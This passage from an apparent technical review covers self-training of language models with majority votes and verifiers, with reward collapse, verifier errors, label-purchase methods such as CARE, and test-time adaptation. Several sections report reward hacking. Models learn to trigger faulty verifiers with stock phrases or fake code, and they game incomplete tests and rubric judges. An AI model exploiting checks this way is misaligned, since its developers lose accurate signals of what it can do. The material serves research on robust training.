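Sheen and Zhou give the verifier perfect knowledge, which removes the problem of bias, but still find other limits. Their verifier accepts a generated answer if it is within a distance δ of the truth. The model adds random noise of size σ̃ to its answers, similar to the randomness a language model uses when it generates text.

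A verifier can only help if the model's answers contain some noise. Suppose a model always answers between 0.4 and 0.6 when the truth is 0, and the verifier accepts anything between −1 and 1. Every answer passes, so the verifier has no effect. If the answers varied more, the verifier could reject those above 1 and keep those nearer the truth. Sheen and Zhou prove that a suitable amount of noise lowers the final error, while too much raises it.

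When training updates all the weights and δ is small compared with the noise, one round multiplies the part of the squared error that comes from the original model by roughly (δ/σ̃)⁴, so halving δ would cut that part to about a sixteenth. Further rounds shrink it at a constant rate.

However, a stricter filter passes fewer answers, so random variation in the remaining sample matters more. It may also accept mainly answers to questions that the model already handles well, particularly if the model's own errors are larger than the noise. The training set then contains few of the cases the model needs to learn.

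The effect also depends on how much of the model can change. Engineers often freeze most of a model's weights to save computation. In Sheen and Zhou's analysis, errors in the frozen weights affect which samples pass the filter and how the other weights adjust to them. Tightening the filter can then reduce the error at first and raise it later. The strictest check therefore may not produce the best training set, even if it never makes a mistake.

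### Finding human data, and keeping it current

All of these methods need information from outside the loop, but human data is becoming harder to separate from generated data. Alemohammad and colleagues found generated images in LAION-5B, a large image collection that developers use to train popular models. Shumailov and colleagues expect companies that collected web text before generated text became common to have an advantage, and suggest that developers share information about where text came from.

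Watermarks, hidden marks that identify generated content, could help developers separate it from human data, but few developers use them. Repeated training could also amplify the marks, as it amplified the cross-hatching in the generated faces. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that existing remedies assume that developers control the training loop, know which model produced the data, or have labels. Accumulation requires the least of developers, because they only have to keep the data they already have.

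Some random mistakes in sorting original from generated data do little harm. In the Gaussian example, if a fifth of the supposedly original samples were really generated, the true share of original data would be 8% instead of 10%, and the variance would settle at 89% instead of 91%. A detector that often mistook unusual human writing for machine output would be more damaging, because it would remove the rare examples that keeping human data is meant to preserve.

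The age of the human data determines how well the model can adapt. Old data acts as an anchor, pulling each generation toward the world as it was when people produced the data. Suppose a change in the world moves the correct mean of the Gaussian from 0 to 1, and 10% of each training set is human data. If all the human data predates the change, the mean stays near 0 however many generations follow. If all of it is fresh, the gap between the model's mean and the correct one shrinks by 10% per generation and halves in about seven generations. If half is old and half is fresh, the mean settles at 0.5, the average of the human data, because the generated data only repeats what the previous model learned.

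Alemohammad and colleagues' results for the fresh data loop support the idea that a model can forget an outdated start, though the real data in their experiments came from the same distribution throughout. Developers whose subject changes over time need to keep collecting human data rather than rely on an archive alone. They may also need to give outdated material less weight, while preserving older material that contains rare knowledge that is still correct.

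## Rewards from a checker compared with rewards from the model's own vote

Collecting human text is slow, but in mathematics and programming a program can often check an answer in seconds. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the kind of training behind ProRL, uses such checks as a steady supply of fresh ground truth. A verifier gives each of the model's answers a reward of 1 or 0. It may compare the final answer with an answer key, run a program against a set of tests, or pass a formal proof to a proof checker such as Lean. GRPO, ProRL's training algorithm, then measures each reward r against the group of answers to the same question:

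advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the unlabelled questions of the test used to evaluate it. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. The model then trains on 32 of those answers, each with a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The rest of the procedure is ordinary RLVR, but because the label comes from the model's own answers, a wrong majority can reinforce itself, as in the earlier 60/40 example.

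The table shows how often single answers were correct before and after this training. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA covers graduate-level science.

| | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before | 12.9% | 35.6% | 46.7% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after | 40.2% | 68.1% | 83.4% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 4.6% | 23.3% | 48.6% | 30.8% |
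| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 10.0% | 32.3% | 63.7% | 34.1% |

Training can make a model's single answers more accurate than the starting model's vote. He et al. report that a trained 7-billion-parameter model answered 68.1% of problems correctly in single attempts, while the starting model's vote over 1,024 attempts was correct on 50.8%.

Results with Qwen2.5-Math need caution, however. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. The model could also reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, which suggests that it had seen many of them before. The Llama gains are smaller but less open to this objection.

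### Why voting can work at first

A wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose 100 attempts at a question include 10 with the right answer, 15 with the same wrong answer, and 75 scattered over other wrong answers. The repeated wrong answer wins the vote, so 15 wrong attempts earn a reward and 10 right ones do not. The other 75 correctly earn nothing, so 75 of the 100 rewards are correct. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one TTRL run, only 37% of the majority labels were right but 92% of the rewards were. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which describes a method that gives a model rewards as messages instead of changing its weights, calls this a "lucky reward". On AIME 2024, its labels were right 16.6% of the time and its rewards 71.7%.

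These percentages make the training signal look better than it is. In the example, 75% of the rewards are correct, but the only answer with a positive advantage is the wrong one. The right answer gets the same negative advantage as the 75 scattered wrong answers. The share of correct rewards also falls as training makes the favoured wrong answer more common. If it grows to 60% of attempts and the others shrink in proportion, only 35% of the rewards are correct.

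The effect of each question on the others better explains the early gains. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) compared how training on votes and training on true labels change a model's weights. Each update adds up the gradients (the directions in which each question pushes the weights) from a batch of questions. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, nearly all the change in the model's output on a question came from the other questions, and less than 1% came from its own gradient. In the first batch they studied in detail, the majority vote was wrong on 76 questions, yet the combined update made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

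For this to work, the errors have to cancel out. If B gradients have the same length and an average cosine of ρ with one another, the length of their sum, relative to a single gradient, is:

√(B × (1 + (B − 1)ρ))

The sum of B gradients grows with the square root of B if their directions are unrelated (ρ of about 0), but eventually grows in proportion to B if they share a direction. Wilson and colleagues measured a ρ of 0.022 for true-label gradients on questions with a correct majority. On questions with a wrong majority, they measured a ρ of about 0.0002 for the errors, meaning the differences between the vote's gradients and the true ones. For 256 gradients, the formula gives a length of 41 for the sum of the true-label gradients and 16 for the sum of the errors, and random directions would also give 16.

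They then used the same set of answers to compare rewards with different kinds of errors. The last column shows the estimated cosine between each reward's expected update and the true-label update. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, though sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Rewards that were wrong | Agreement with true labels |
|---|---|---|
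| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True rewards, 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True rewards, 10% flipped by answer length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| True rewards, 20% flipped by answer length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True rewards, 30% flipped by answer length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

Flipping rewards by length means denying them to the longest correct answers and giving them to the shortest incorrect ones. The same number of errors does far more harm when the errors on all the questions reinforce the same bad habit.

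This evidence is strong for single updates, where the result held for five models, but weaker for whole training runs, where it covers one Qwen model and mostly 20 steps. On MATH-500, rewards from votes raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 points, and rewards from true labels raised it by 26.2. But the accuracy of a vote over 64 answers rose by only 2.6 points with rewards from votes, compared with 9.9 with true labels. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap in an earlier comparison at step 10. The errors from successive steps also shared a small common direction, so they built up slightly faster than random errors would.

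Taking the votes from a frozen copy of the original model, like the fixed teacher for image classifiers, would be an obvious way to interrupt the loop. Wilson and colleagues found that the frozen model's labels were nearly as accurate as the current model's but produced far less of the update that true labels would produce. Anchoring the labels would therefore have a drawback here too.

### What the vote converges on

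The 60/40 example illustrated the theorem of He and colleagues that voting on a single question drives a model to certainty in its initial majority answer. In that example every update reached its optimum, but a real update covers only a fraction η of the distance. The theorem makes two assumptions: the majority answer never changes, and η always stays above some fixed positive number. Close to the end, each step then multiplies the remaining probability of all other answers by about:

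1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β))

When β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 1 and η is 0.1, this factor is 0.94, so the remainder halves about every 11 steps. In the limit, the model keeps only the lines of reasoning that led to the majority answer, in their original proportions.

The "majority" answer need not come from more than half of the attempts. In a test on four separate problems, with 1,024 attempts per step, the most common answer started with between 7% and 15% of the attempts. It remained the most common throughout, and after 50 steps it made up at least 98.5% of the attempts on every problem.

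Larger votes make the first assumption safer, but they do not make the model's most likely answer correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors in the model's most likely answer from sampling errors, in which a small sample misses that answer. For questions with two possible answers, the chance of a sampling error is at most e^(−2mγ²), where m is the number of attempts and γ is the distance of the answer's probability from one half. Sampling errors therefore quickly become rare as attempts are added. In the 60/40 example, where the wrong answer is more likely, going from nine attempts to 65 cuts the chance of a correct majority from 27% to about 5%.

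Wang and colleagues conclude that, in general, only outside information can identify a wrong majority, because a confident wrong answer looks the same as a confident right one. Their method updates the model more cautiously when the vote is split. It matched or beat the strongest earlier voting method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it addresses only sampling errors.

The theorem also assumes that training on other questions does not change a question's majority answer, but Wilson and colleagues found that it can. Of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, none of which were in the training set, 66 had a wrong majority at first. After 20 steps of training with votes, 13 of those 66 had a correct majority, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. The theorem is therefore unreliable for the first steps of training on large and varied batches.

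### Long runs and small datasets

He and colleagues also tested what happens when such training continues, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, and about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early on, training on the model's own votes matched or beat training on true labels on three competition tests. Then accuracy fell while the measured reward kept rising. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards in one of these runs dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 in about 260 steps, roughly one pass through the problems.

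The researchers tried many settings to prevent this. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts per question and within 220 with 16. Runs with eight or fewer lasted the whole pass. A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed by about 1,000 steps, or four passes. Four other rewards based on the model's own confidence also failed to provide a lasting signal. For example, rewarding the total probability of an answer produced very short answers, and rewarding low entropy produced repetitive ones.

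Nobody has traced the gradients through such a collapse, so its link to the cancelling errors is uncertain. The two may be connected because the easiest way for a model to agree with itself is to adopt a habit that works on every question, such as always giving the same output. These errors share a direction, so a larger batch would not cancel them.

In experiments by He and colleagues, training on small datasets did not collapse. Each run had 600 steps, and only the number of problems varied. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while runs with 512 or more did not. Across three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did. In another test, they chose 32 problems for which nearly all of the model's initial majority answers were wrong. The model became certain of its wrong answers, yet its accuracy on two separate tests improved.

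They attribute this to the model memorising particular answers from a small set without changing its general behaviour. Consistent with this, the KL divergence from the original model after 600 steps was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. The advantage formula also suggests that a small set soon stops changing the model, because once all the attempts at a question agree, they earn the same reward and the question has no further effect. This may be why TTRL, which trained on tests of 30 to 500 questions, reported improvement without collapse. It also means that the method is safest for brief adaptation to a few questions, not continual learning from a growing supply.

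Average scores can hide losses even when a run looks stable. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models trained with votes in which 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The average accuracy of single answers still stayed level or rose.

### Differences between models and subjects

Most of these experiments use Qwen models and mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems, such as finding the largest island on a grid. With 1,024 training questions, majority voting helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pretraining, on mathematics and science. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved for a while on science, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output.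 The other models did not improve. Rewarding a model's confidence instead of its votes led to collapse in every case.

The Llama gains that Zuo and colleagues report seem to conflict with this result, but they trained and tested each model on the same small set of questions. Rahman and colleagues used larger training sets and separate tests, so their experiment is the better guide to whether a model has learned something general.

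They also replaced some of the true labels with the model's own most common wrong answers. Replacing up to 30% made little difference in most settings. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% of the labels wrong, but Llama got worse on those subjects at 50%, as did Qwen on graph problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar experiment in which accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the labels wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. These wrong labels stayed fixed as the model changed. That may be why they did less damage than votes, which can follow the model's errors as they grow.

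Rahman and colleagues found that the fragile models earned high rewards sooner, but often with reasoning that did not support their answers. The researchers take this as a sign of memorisation. A small Llama model that had failed to improve with majority voting did improve after further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by training on 43,500 examples with worked reasoning and correct final answers. Voting thus relied on outside information from this earlier training.

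A short training run with votes can also help engineers choose a model for ordinary RLVR. He and colleagues compared seven models and found that the ones that took longer to collapse under voting gained more from training with true rewards. They say this test needs no true labels, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards are correct, which can't be measured without true labels.

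### Whether a verifier is ground truth

A verifier can be wrong, and Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of such errors. The table gives examples from their survey.

| Verifier | Common error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that compare an answer with a key | Rejecting right answers | Missed 7% to 14% of right answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science |
| Unit tests | Accepting wrong programs | An attacker got a wrong repair past the tests on 28.5% of sampled software tasks |
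| Lean proof checker | Accepting a valid proof of the wrong statement | An audit of five benchmarks found some statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove |
| Language-model judge | Accepting wrong answers | Accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500 |

These tendencies have exceptions. Tests written by language models often reject correct programs. Answer keys can also be wrong, and 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, were incorrect.

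Random errors do limited harm. Suppose a verifier approves 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, whatever the answers look like. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so the difference is 0.6 instead of 1. In general, the difference is:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers approved) − (share of right answers rejected)

In theory, the speed of learning is proportional to J, so learning stops when J is 0 and reverses when J is negative. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, so J alone does not predict the outcome. Random errors can also lower final accuracy when the number of steps is fixed.

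A random error cannot grow through training, because nothing the model writes makes the error more likely. But if an error depends on the wording or format of an answer, a model can learn to trigger it, even when the judge comes from outside the loop. One such language-model judge tended to approve answers that began with a stock phrase, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

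### Approvals that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied verifier errors on a task where they knew every correct answer. They trained two models to add and subtract decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and deliberately added faults to the verifier. With an exact verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

In one group of runs, the faulty verifier approved every answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and kept doing mostly correct arithmetic. Accuracy improved, then leveled off because every answer now earned a reward, so the rewards no longer favored correct answers. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation computer code and made up the result, and its accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6%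 with the exact verifier, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by calculating the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have earned from an exact verifier. A common trigger with a negative advantage leads to collapse, because training rewards a habit correlated with wrong answers. A common trigger with a positive advantage usually leads to a plateau. A rare trigger with a negative advantage tends to disappear before the model can exploit it.

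The verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk. In another experiment, the verifier approved any answer within a certain distance of the correct one, and accuracy reached a plateau. The researchers then removed half of this range, so that the verifier approved errors on only one side of the correct answer. The new verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models trained with it did worse, plausibly because the one-sided range trained them to guess consistently too high or too low.

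Wrongly rejecting right answers was less harmful. When a verifier rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other got past the language detector by repeating English words. Both then learned arithmetic, although more slowly. But a model cannot learn a subject from a verifier that rejects every answer in it.

### How often a trusted verifier must step in

An exact verifier may take too many resources to use at every step, so Egashira and colleagues alternated it with the faulty one. Where the faulty verifier alone caused a plateau, using the exact verifier once every ten steps was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. Where the faulty verifier caused collapse, the same schedule slowed it only slightly, and preventing it took an exact check every two steps.

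The advantage formula helps explain the gap. At a plateau, almost every answer contains the trigger and earns the same reward from the faulty verifier, so the steps between exact checks have little effect. The model learns mainly from the one exact step in ten, so it takes longer. During a collapse, the faulty steps reinforce the wrong behaviour, and nine of them can outweigh one exact step.

In most cases, the exact checks did not remove the trigger. The model learned to combine it with correct reasoning, and the faulty verifier's rate of false approvals still rose to nearly 100%. If engineers later stopped the exact checks, the remaining verifier could no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The required frequency of exact checks may also differ in other settings, since the experiment used one arithmetic task and faults the researchers had designed.

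Repairing the verifier can also help, though attackers or the model may find new weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe how researchers retrained judges on phrases known to fool them. The retraining prevented all eight collapses caused by false approvals, but new phrases still fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

Engineers can also use a verifier to check the vote. In one method in the survey, the majority answer among the model's attempts becomes the label only if it is proved in Lean. Across nine benchmarks, one model averaged 35.40% with this method and 35.56% with true labels. Checking one answer per question takes less computation than checking every attempt, and it stops a wrong majority answer from becoming the label as long as the formal statement matches the question. Engineers can also buy true labels for part of the data.

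He and colleagues had the model check its own work on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. The share of correct rewards fell around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checks, then recovered and stayed above one half while true performance kept improving. Self-checking worked better than rewarding confidence, but it is weaker protection than a program that does the arithmetic independently, because the model was still judging its own answers.

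### Learning only what the verifier tests

A verifier leaves a model more room to change than an anchor or a reset does, because it does not pull the model back toward its original weights. Its main limitation is that the model can learn only from tasks that someone can check. Even on those tasks, the reward covers only what the verifier tests. If a programming library changes but nobody updates the tests, training will keep rewarding code for the old version.

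A rising reward may therefore reflect a narrower skill than the one engineers want. Gupta and Joshi cite a logic benchmark in which models had to find a general rule but were graded only on the labels the rule produced. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one instead, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In another study, incomplete programming tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, while accuracy on separate tests barely changed.

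The problem is harder in medicine and open-ended writing, where there may be no single right answer. Developers often use a language model to score each response against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. In one medical experiment in the survey, the share of newly credited rubric items that the response did not satisfy grew from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge. There was no such trend with a stronger judge. Even so, when other judges compared whole responses without the rubric, they preferred the original model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. The stronger judge had applied the rubric more accurately, but the rubric left out much of what made a response good.

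## Buying true labels for a small share of the data

When no program can check an answer, a person may have to supply the right one, and expert labels are expensive. Engineers can cut the cost by buying labels for only some of the data and letting the model label the rest. In the 60/40 example, truth had to make up more than half of the reward before the error stopped growing. A bought label instead settles one question completely and leaves the others to the vote, so the result depends on which questions get labels as well as how many.

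Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, using language models that train on mathematics problems. They first trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on majority votes. Accuracy rose and then fell sharply, as in the long runs described in the previous section, and the share of correct votes was already falling before the collapse. When the researchers hid only the questions with wrong votes, training stayed stable. This is strong evidence that the wrong votes cause the collapse, and they report the same pattern in logic puzzles. Hiding those questions is not a practical remedy, however, because it requires the true answer to every question.

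### The corrective advantage gap

Some wrong votes do more damage than others. The corrective advantage gap measures how far the vote's training signal is from the one the true label would give. If A holds the GRPO advantages of a group of answers under the true label, and Ã holds their advantages under the vote, then:

gap = ‖A − Ã‖ = √(Σ_g (A_g − Ã_g)²)

In an example from the paper, a model makes eight attempts at a question whose answer is 6. Two attempts give 3, which becomes the label. One attempt gives 6, and the remaining five give other wrong answers or no answer.

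| Attempts | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the true label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that give 3 | +1.73 | −0.38 | 2.11 |
| One that gives 6 | −0.58 | +2.65 | 3.22 |
| Five others | −0.58 | −0.38 | 0.20 |

The gap is √(2 × 2.11² + 3.22² + 5 × 0.20²), or 4.41. A correct vote has a gap of zero. The next table applies the same formula to other groups of eight with a wrong vote.

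| Attempts for the winning wrong answer | Correct attempts | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 3 | 5.33 |
| 5 | 3 | 5.66 |
| 7 | 1 | 5.66 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The gap is largest when every attempt gives either the winning wrong answer or the right one, because the two signals are then exact opposites. When no attempt is right, a true label can only remove the push toward the wrong answer. When all eight attempts agree on a wrong answer, the gap is zero, because GRPO learns nothing from a group with equal rewards. A true label would not help in that case unless engineers also trained the model directly on the right answer.

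Wang and colleagues prove that a larger gap lowers the best possible agreement between the vote's update and the true one. In the simplest case, where the attempts affect the weights independently and with equal strength, the cosine between the two updates is 1 − gap²/(2G) for G attempts, which gives −0.22 for the example above. If some combinations of attempts affect the weights much more than others, the bound becomes loose, and the update can be fairly good despite a large gap. The gap is also measured separately for each question, so it doesn't capture whether errors on different questions cancel out, as Wilson and colleagues found they often do.

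The researchers tested the measure by buying labels only for questions with wrong votes. Choosing the questions with the largest gaps improved performance most. Training still collapsed when they chose questions at random, by how widely the answers varied, or by how low a probability the model assigned to its own answers.

### CARE: keep, buy or discard

Engineers cannot use the gap directly to decide which labels to buy, because calculating it requires the true label. CARE, the method Wang and colleagues propose, predicts the gap instead. In each batch of 64 questions, the language model attempts each question eight times and takes a vote. A small neural network then estimates the probability that each vote is right. Its inputs include the language model's internal signals, the lengths of the attempts, and how the attempts divide among answers. CARE keeps the votes with the highest estimates,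 25% of them for the two larger models and 10% for the smallest. It multiplies their advantages by the estimated probability, so a less certain vote has less influence.

For the remaining questions, a second network predicts how many of the other attempts would be right if the vote were wrong. That number and the number of votes for the winning answer determine the gap. Suppose the winning answer has two votes, and the network gives equal chances to zero and one correct attempts among the other six. The expected gap is then halfway between 2.83 and 4.41, or 3.62. CARE buys labels for the questions with the largest expected gaps until it reaches its budget, and discards the rest. With a 20% budget and 25% of votes kept, a batch of 64 questions has 16 kept votes, about 13 bought labels and 35 discarded questions.

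The selector must also learn from bought labels. CARE uses each one to train the language model and to show the two networks whether their predictions were right. During a warm-up period, before the networks have learned much, CARE keeps no votes and trains the language model only on bought labels.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests. All three methods that buy labels have a 20% budget.

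| | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Votes alone | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Random purchase, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Largest true gaps, votes for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True labels for every question | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

CARE closed 55% to 88% of the gap between voting and full labels. The benefit was greater on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 9.4% with votes alone, 10.5% with labels bought at random, 91.0% with CARE and 92.7% with full labels. On mathematics, the smallest model needed a 40% label budget to match full labels.

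Random purchase did no better than voting alone, and its training curve still collapsed. The study's stated aim is to find the best checkpoint, so the scores in the table may not reflect the later decline. Random purchase is weak because it doesn't target the wrong votes. If 40% of the votes are wrong, most of the money goes to questions where the vote was already right. Buying a random 20% of the labels then corrects only a fifth of the errors and leaves 32% of all questions with a wrong label. As training makes more votes wrong, the purchases still correct only a fifth of them.

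When Wang and colleagues trained only on the randomly bought labels and ignored the other 80% of the data, accuracy was higher than when they also trained on the votes for that 80%. The harm from such votes probably explains why CARE beat selection by true gaps, which had perfect information about where to buy labels but trained on every remaining vote. CARE's advantage therefore comes partly from discarding data, not only from choosing good questions to label. The votes it kept were still useful, since removing them lowered performance on all three models.

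### Checking the vote instead of buying the answer

When an automatic check takes a lot of computation, engineers can save computation by checking only the model's most common answer. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Lean proof checker. The model makes eight attempts at a problem, and other models translate the problem and the most common answer into a formal statement and try to prove it. If Lean accepts the proof, the attempts that gave that answer earn a reward of 1.

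A correct answer can fail the check because the translation or the search for a proof failed. When a check fails, JURY-RL slightly penalises the majority answer and rewards the other attempts according to how common their answers are among themselves. Suppose four attempts give A, two give B, one gives C and one gives D, and Lean cannot confirm A. With the paper's settings, GRPO's advantages are about −0.04 for each A, +1.46 for each B, and −1.37 for C and D. The second most common answer therefore gains most, although nothing has checked it. If A was right, this update trains the model towards a wrong answer.

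The researchers compared this fallback with simpler ones on nine benchmarks. Averaged over three models, accuracy was 37.1% with the fallback, 35.8% with no reward after a failed check, and 31.0% with a reward for the majority anyway. It was 37.0% with full labels and 35.0% with ordinary voting. Rewarding the majority whether or not the check succeeds is the same rule as ordinary voting, yet the two scores differ by four points. Differences between training runs or implementations could therefore explain the fallback's 1.3-point lead over giving no reward.

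The check is also imperfect, partly because the formal statement may not match the original problem. On the training problems, JURY-RL's checker approved 88.0% of the correct answers it examined, and 84.5% of the answers it approved were correct. A language-model judge approved 96.1% of the correct answers, but only 75.9% of the answers it approved were correct.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) lets a less reliable check influence the vote without deciding it. A small language model turns the calculations in each attempt into a Python program. If the program's result matches the attempt's answer, that attempt counts as five votes instead of one. Suppose 24 of 64 attempts give the same wrong answer and three of those pass the check, while 12 give the right answer and eight of those pass. The wrong answer gets 21 + 15 = 36 votes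 and the right one gets 4 + 40 = 44, so the right answer becomes the label.

This method beat ordinary voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three mathematics tests. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 20.8%, but on the easier MATH-500 only from 73.0% to 74.6%. Counting only the attempts that passed the check worked less well, because the checker was right about only 73.2% of attempts and discarded some correct answers. A very weak checker made the labels less stable than ordinary voting did.

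The check is best at catching calculation errors. If an attempt sets up the wrong equation and solves it correctly, the program may repeat the mistake and confirm the answer. The gains were larger on logic puzzles, where the checker translated each puzzle into formal constraints and a solver tested them. Accuracy on these puzzles was 52.1% before training, 48.6% after training on votes and 78.5% after training on the weighted votes.

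### Labels for a classifier in use

An image classifier can also request labels while it adapts. *Active Test-Time Adaptation* (Gui, Li and Ji, 2024) introduces a method for this called SimATTA. For images classified with high confidence, SimATTA uses the frozen source model's labels, which act as an anchor. It groups the uncertain images by similarity and requests a label for one representative of each new group. It then trains on both sets of labeled images.

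SimATTA needs uncertain images to adapt to new kinds of image and confident ones to preserve its old skill. In one experiment, fine-tuning on 300 uncertain images with true labels gave a loss of 0.77 on new kinds of image and 0.85 on the original kind. Fine-tuning on 300 confident images gave a loss of 1.88 on the new kinds and 0.06 on the original.

The table shows the accuracy of a classifier trained on photographs as it adapted to paintings, then cartoons, then sketches. The last column gives its accuracy on photographs afterwards.

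| | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches | Photographs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 59.4% | 28.0% | 42.9% | 99.7% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 68.1% | 64.9% | 54.6% | 98.7% |
| Tent | 67.3% | 64.6% | 44.7% | 97.6% |
| EATA | 67.0% | 64.7% | 50.3% | 98.6% |
| SimATTA, fewer than 300 labels | 76.9% | 70.9% | 75.4% | 98.8% |
| SimATTA, up to 500 labels | 77.9% | 76.0% | 76.3% | 98.6% |

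On all three new kinds of image, Tent and EATA did no better than simply updating the normalisation statistics, while using fewer than 300 labels raised accuracy. The larger label budget added five points on cartoons and about one point on the other two.

Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026), in *WISE-ATTA*, reduced the budget to at most one label per batch of 64 images. Their method requests a label when a batch has unusually many confident predictions compared with recent batches. It picks the image on which the model's prediction differs most from that of a slowly moving average of the model. This is meant to correct the model when it is adapting well overall, using an image on which its prediction is still changing.

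On one pass through the 15 ImageNet corruptions, ETA had an error of 56.9% without labels. WISE-ATTA reached 54.2% with one label per two batches and 53.3% with one per batch. HILTTA, an earlier method, reached 53.7% with three labels per batch. At one label per two batches, requesting labels at random times gave an error of 54.9%, so WISE-ATTA's timing lowered the error by 0.7 points.

The first few labels bring most of the benefit. On a set of sketches, one label per 320 images cut a vision transformer's error from 66.8% to 59.1%. When Huzaifa and colleagues skipped updates on every batch without a label, the average error over four tests rose only from 55.7% to 55.8%. Self-training on the unlabelled batches contributed almost nothing, so an engineer could omit it to remove most opportunities for self-reinforcement. But these streams are much shorter than CCC, so they do not establish how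 few labels would prevent a slow collapse.

A cheaper option is to ask annotators only whether the model's prediction is right. A "yes" confirms the whole label, but a "no" rules out only one class. With 1,000 classes, a full label can provide about ten bits of information and a yes-or-no answer at most one. If the model gives a wrong class 97% probability, a "no" shows that this figure should be lower, but not which of the other 999 classes should be higher. Such feedback is most useful when people can recognise a mistake quickly but would need much longer to name the right class.

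### Late labels and confident errors

Wang and colleagues trained on 17,398 problems, so even a 20% budget could require about 3,500 answers for each pass through the data. Their dataset already contained the answers, and the experiment did not include the time or cost of obtaining them. The questions a selector ranks as most useful may also take people the longest to answer, because the model tends to be unreliable on hard problems.

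Human labels take time to arrive, and the model keeps changing in the meantime. Huzaifa and colleagues tested delays of up to 200 batches, or 12,800 images, on the set of sketches, with one label for every two batches. The figures are error rates.

| Delay in batches | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.6% | 65.3% | 65.2% | 65.8% | 66.2% |
| Vision transformer | 58.0% | 67.9% | 71.9% | 92.2% | 93.0% |

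The ResNet-50 lost less than two points. For the vision transformer, labels that arrived 50 batches late were slightly worse than no labels, and longer delays made the model nearly useless. Two other ways of choosing labels also failed badly with the vision transformer, so WISE-ATTA's timing rule was not the main cause. The late labels were correct, but the model had drifted by the time they arrived, and the researchers suggest giving older labels less weight.

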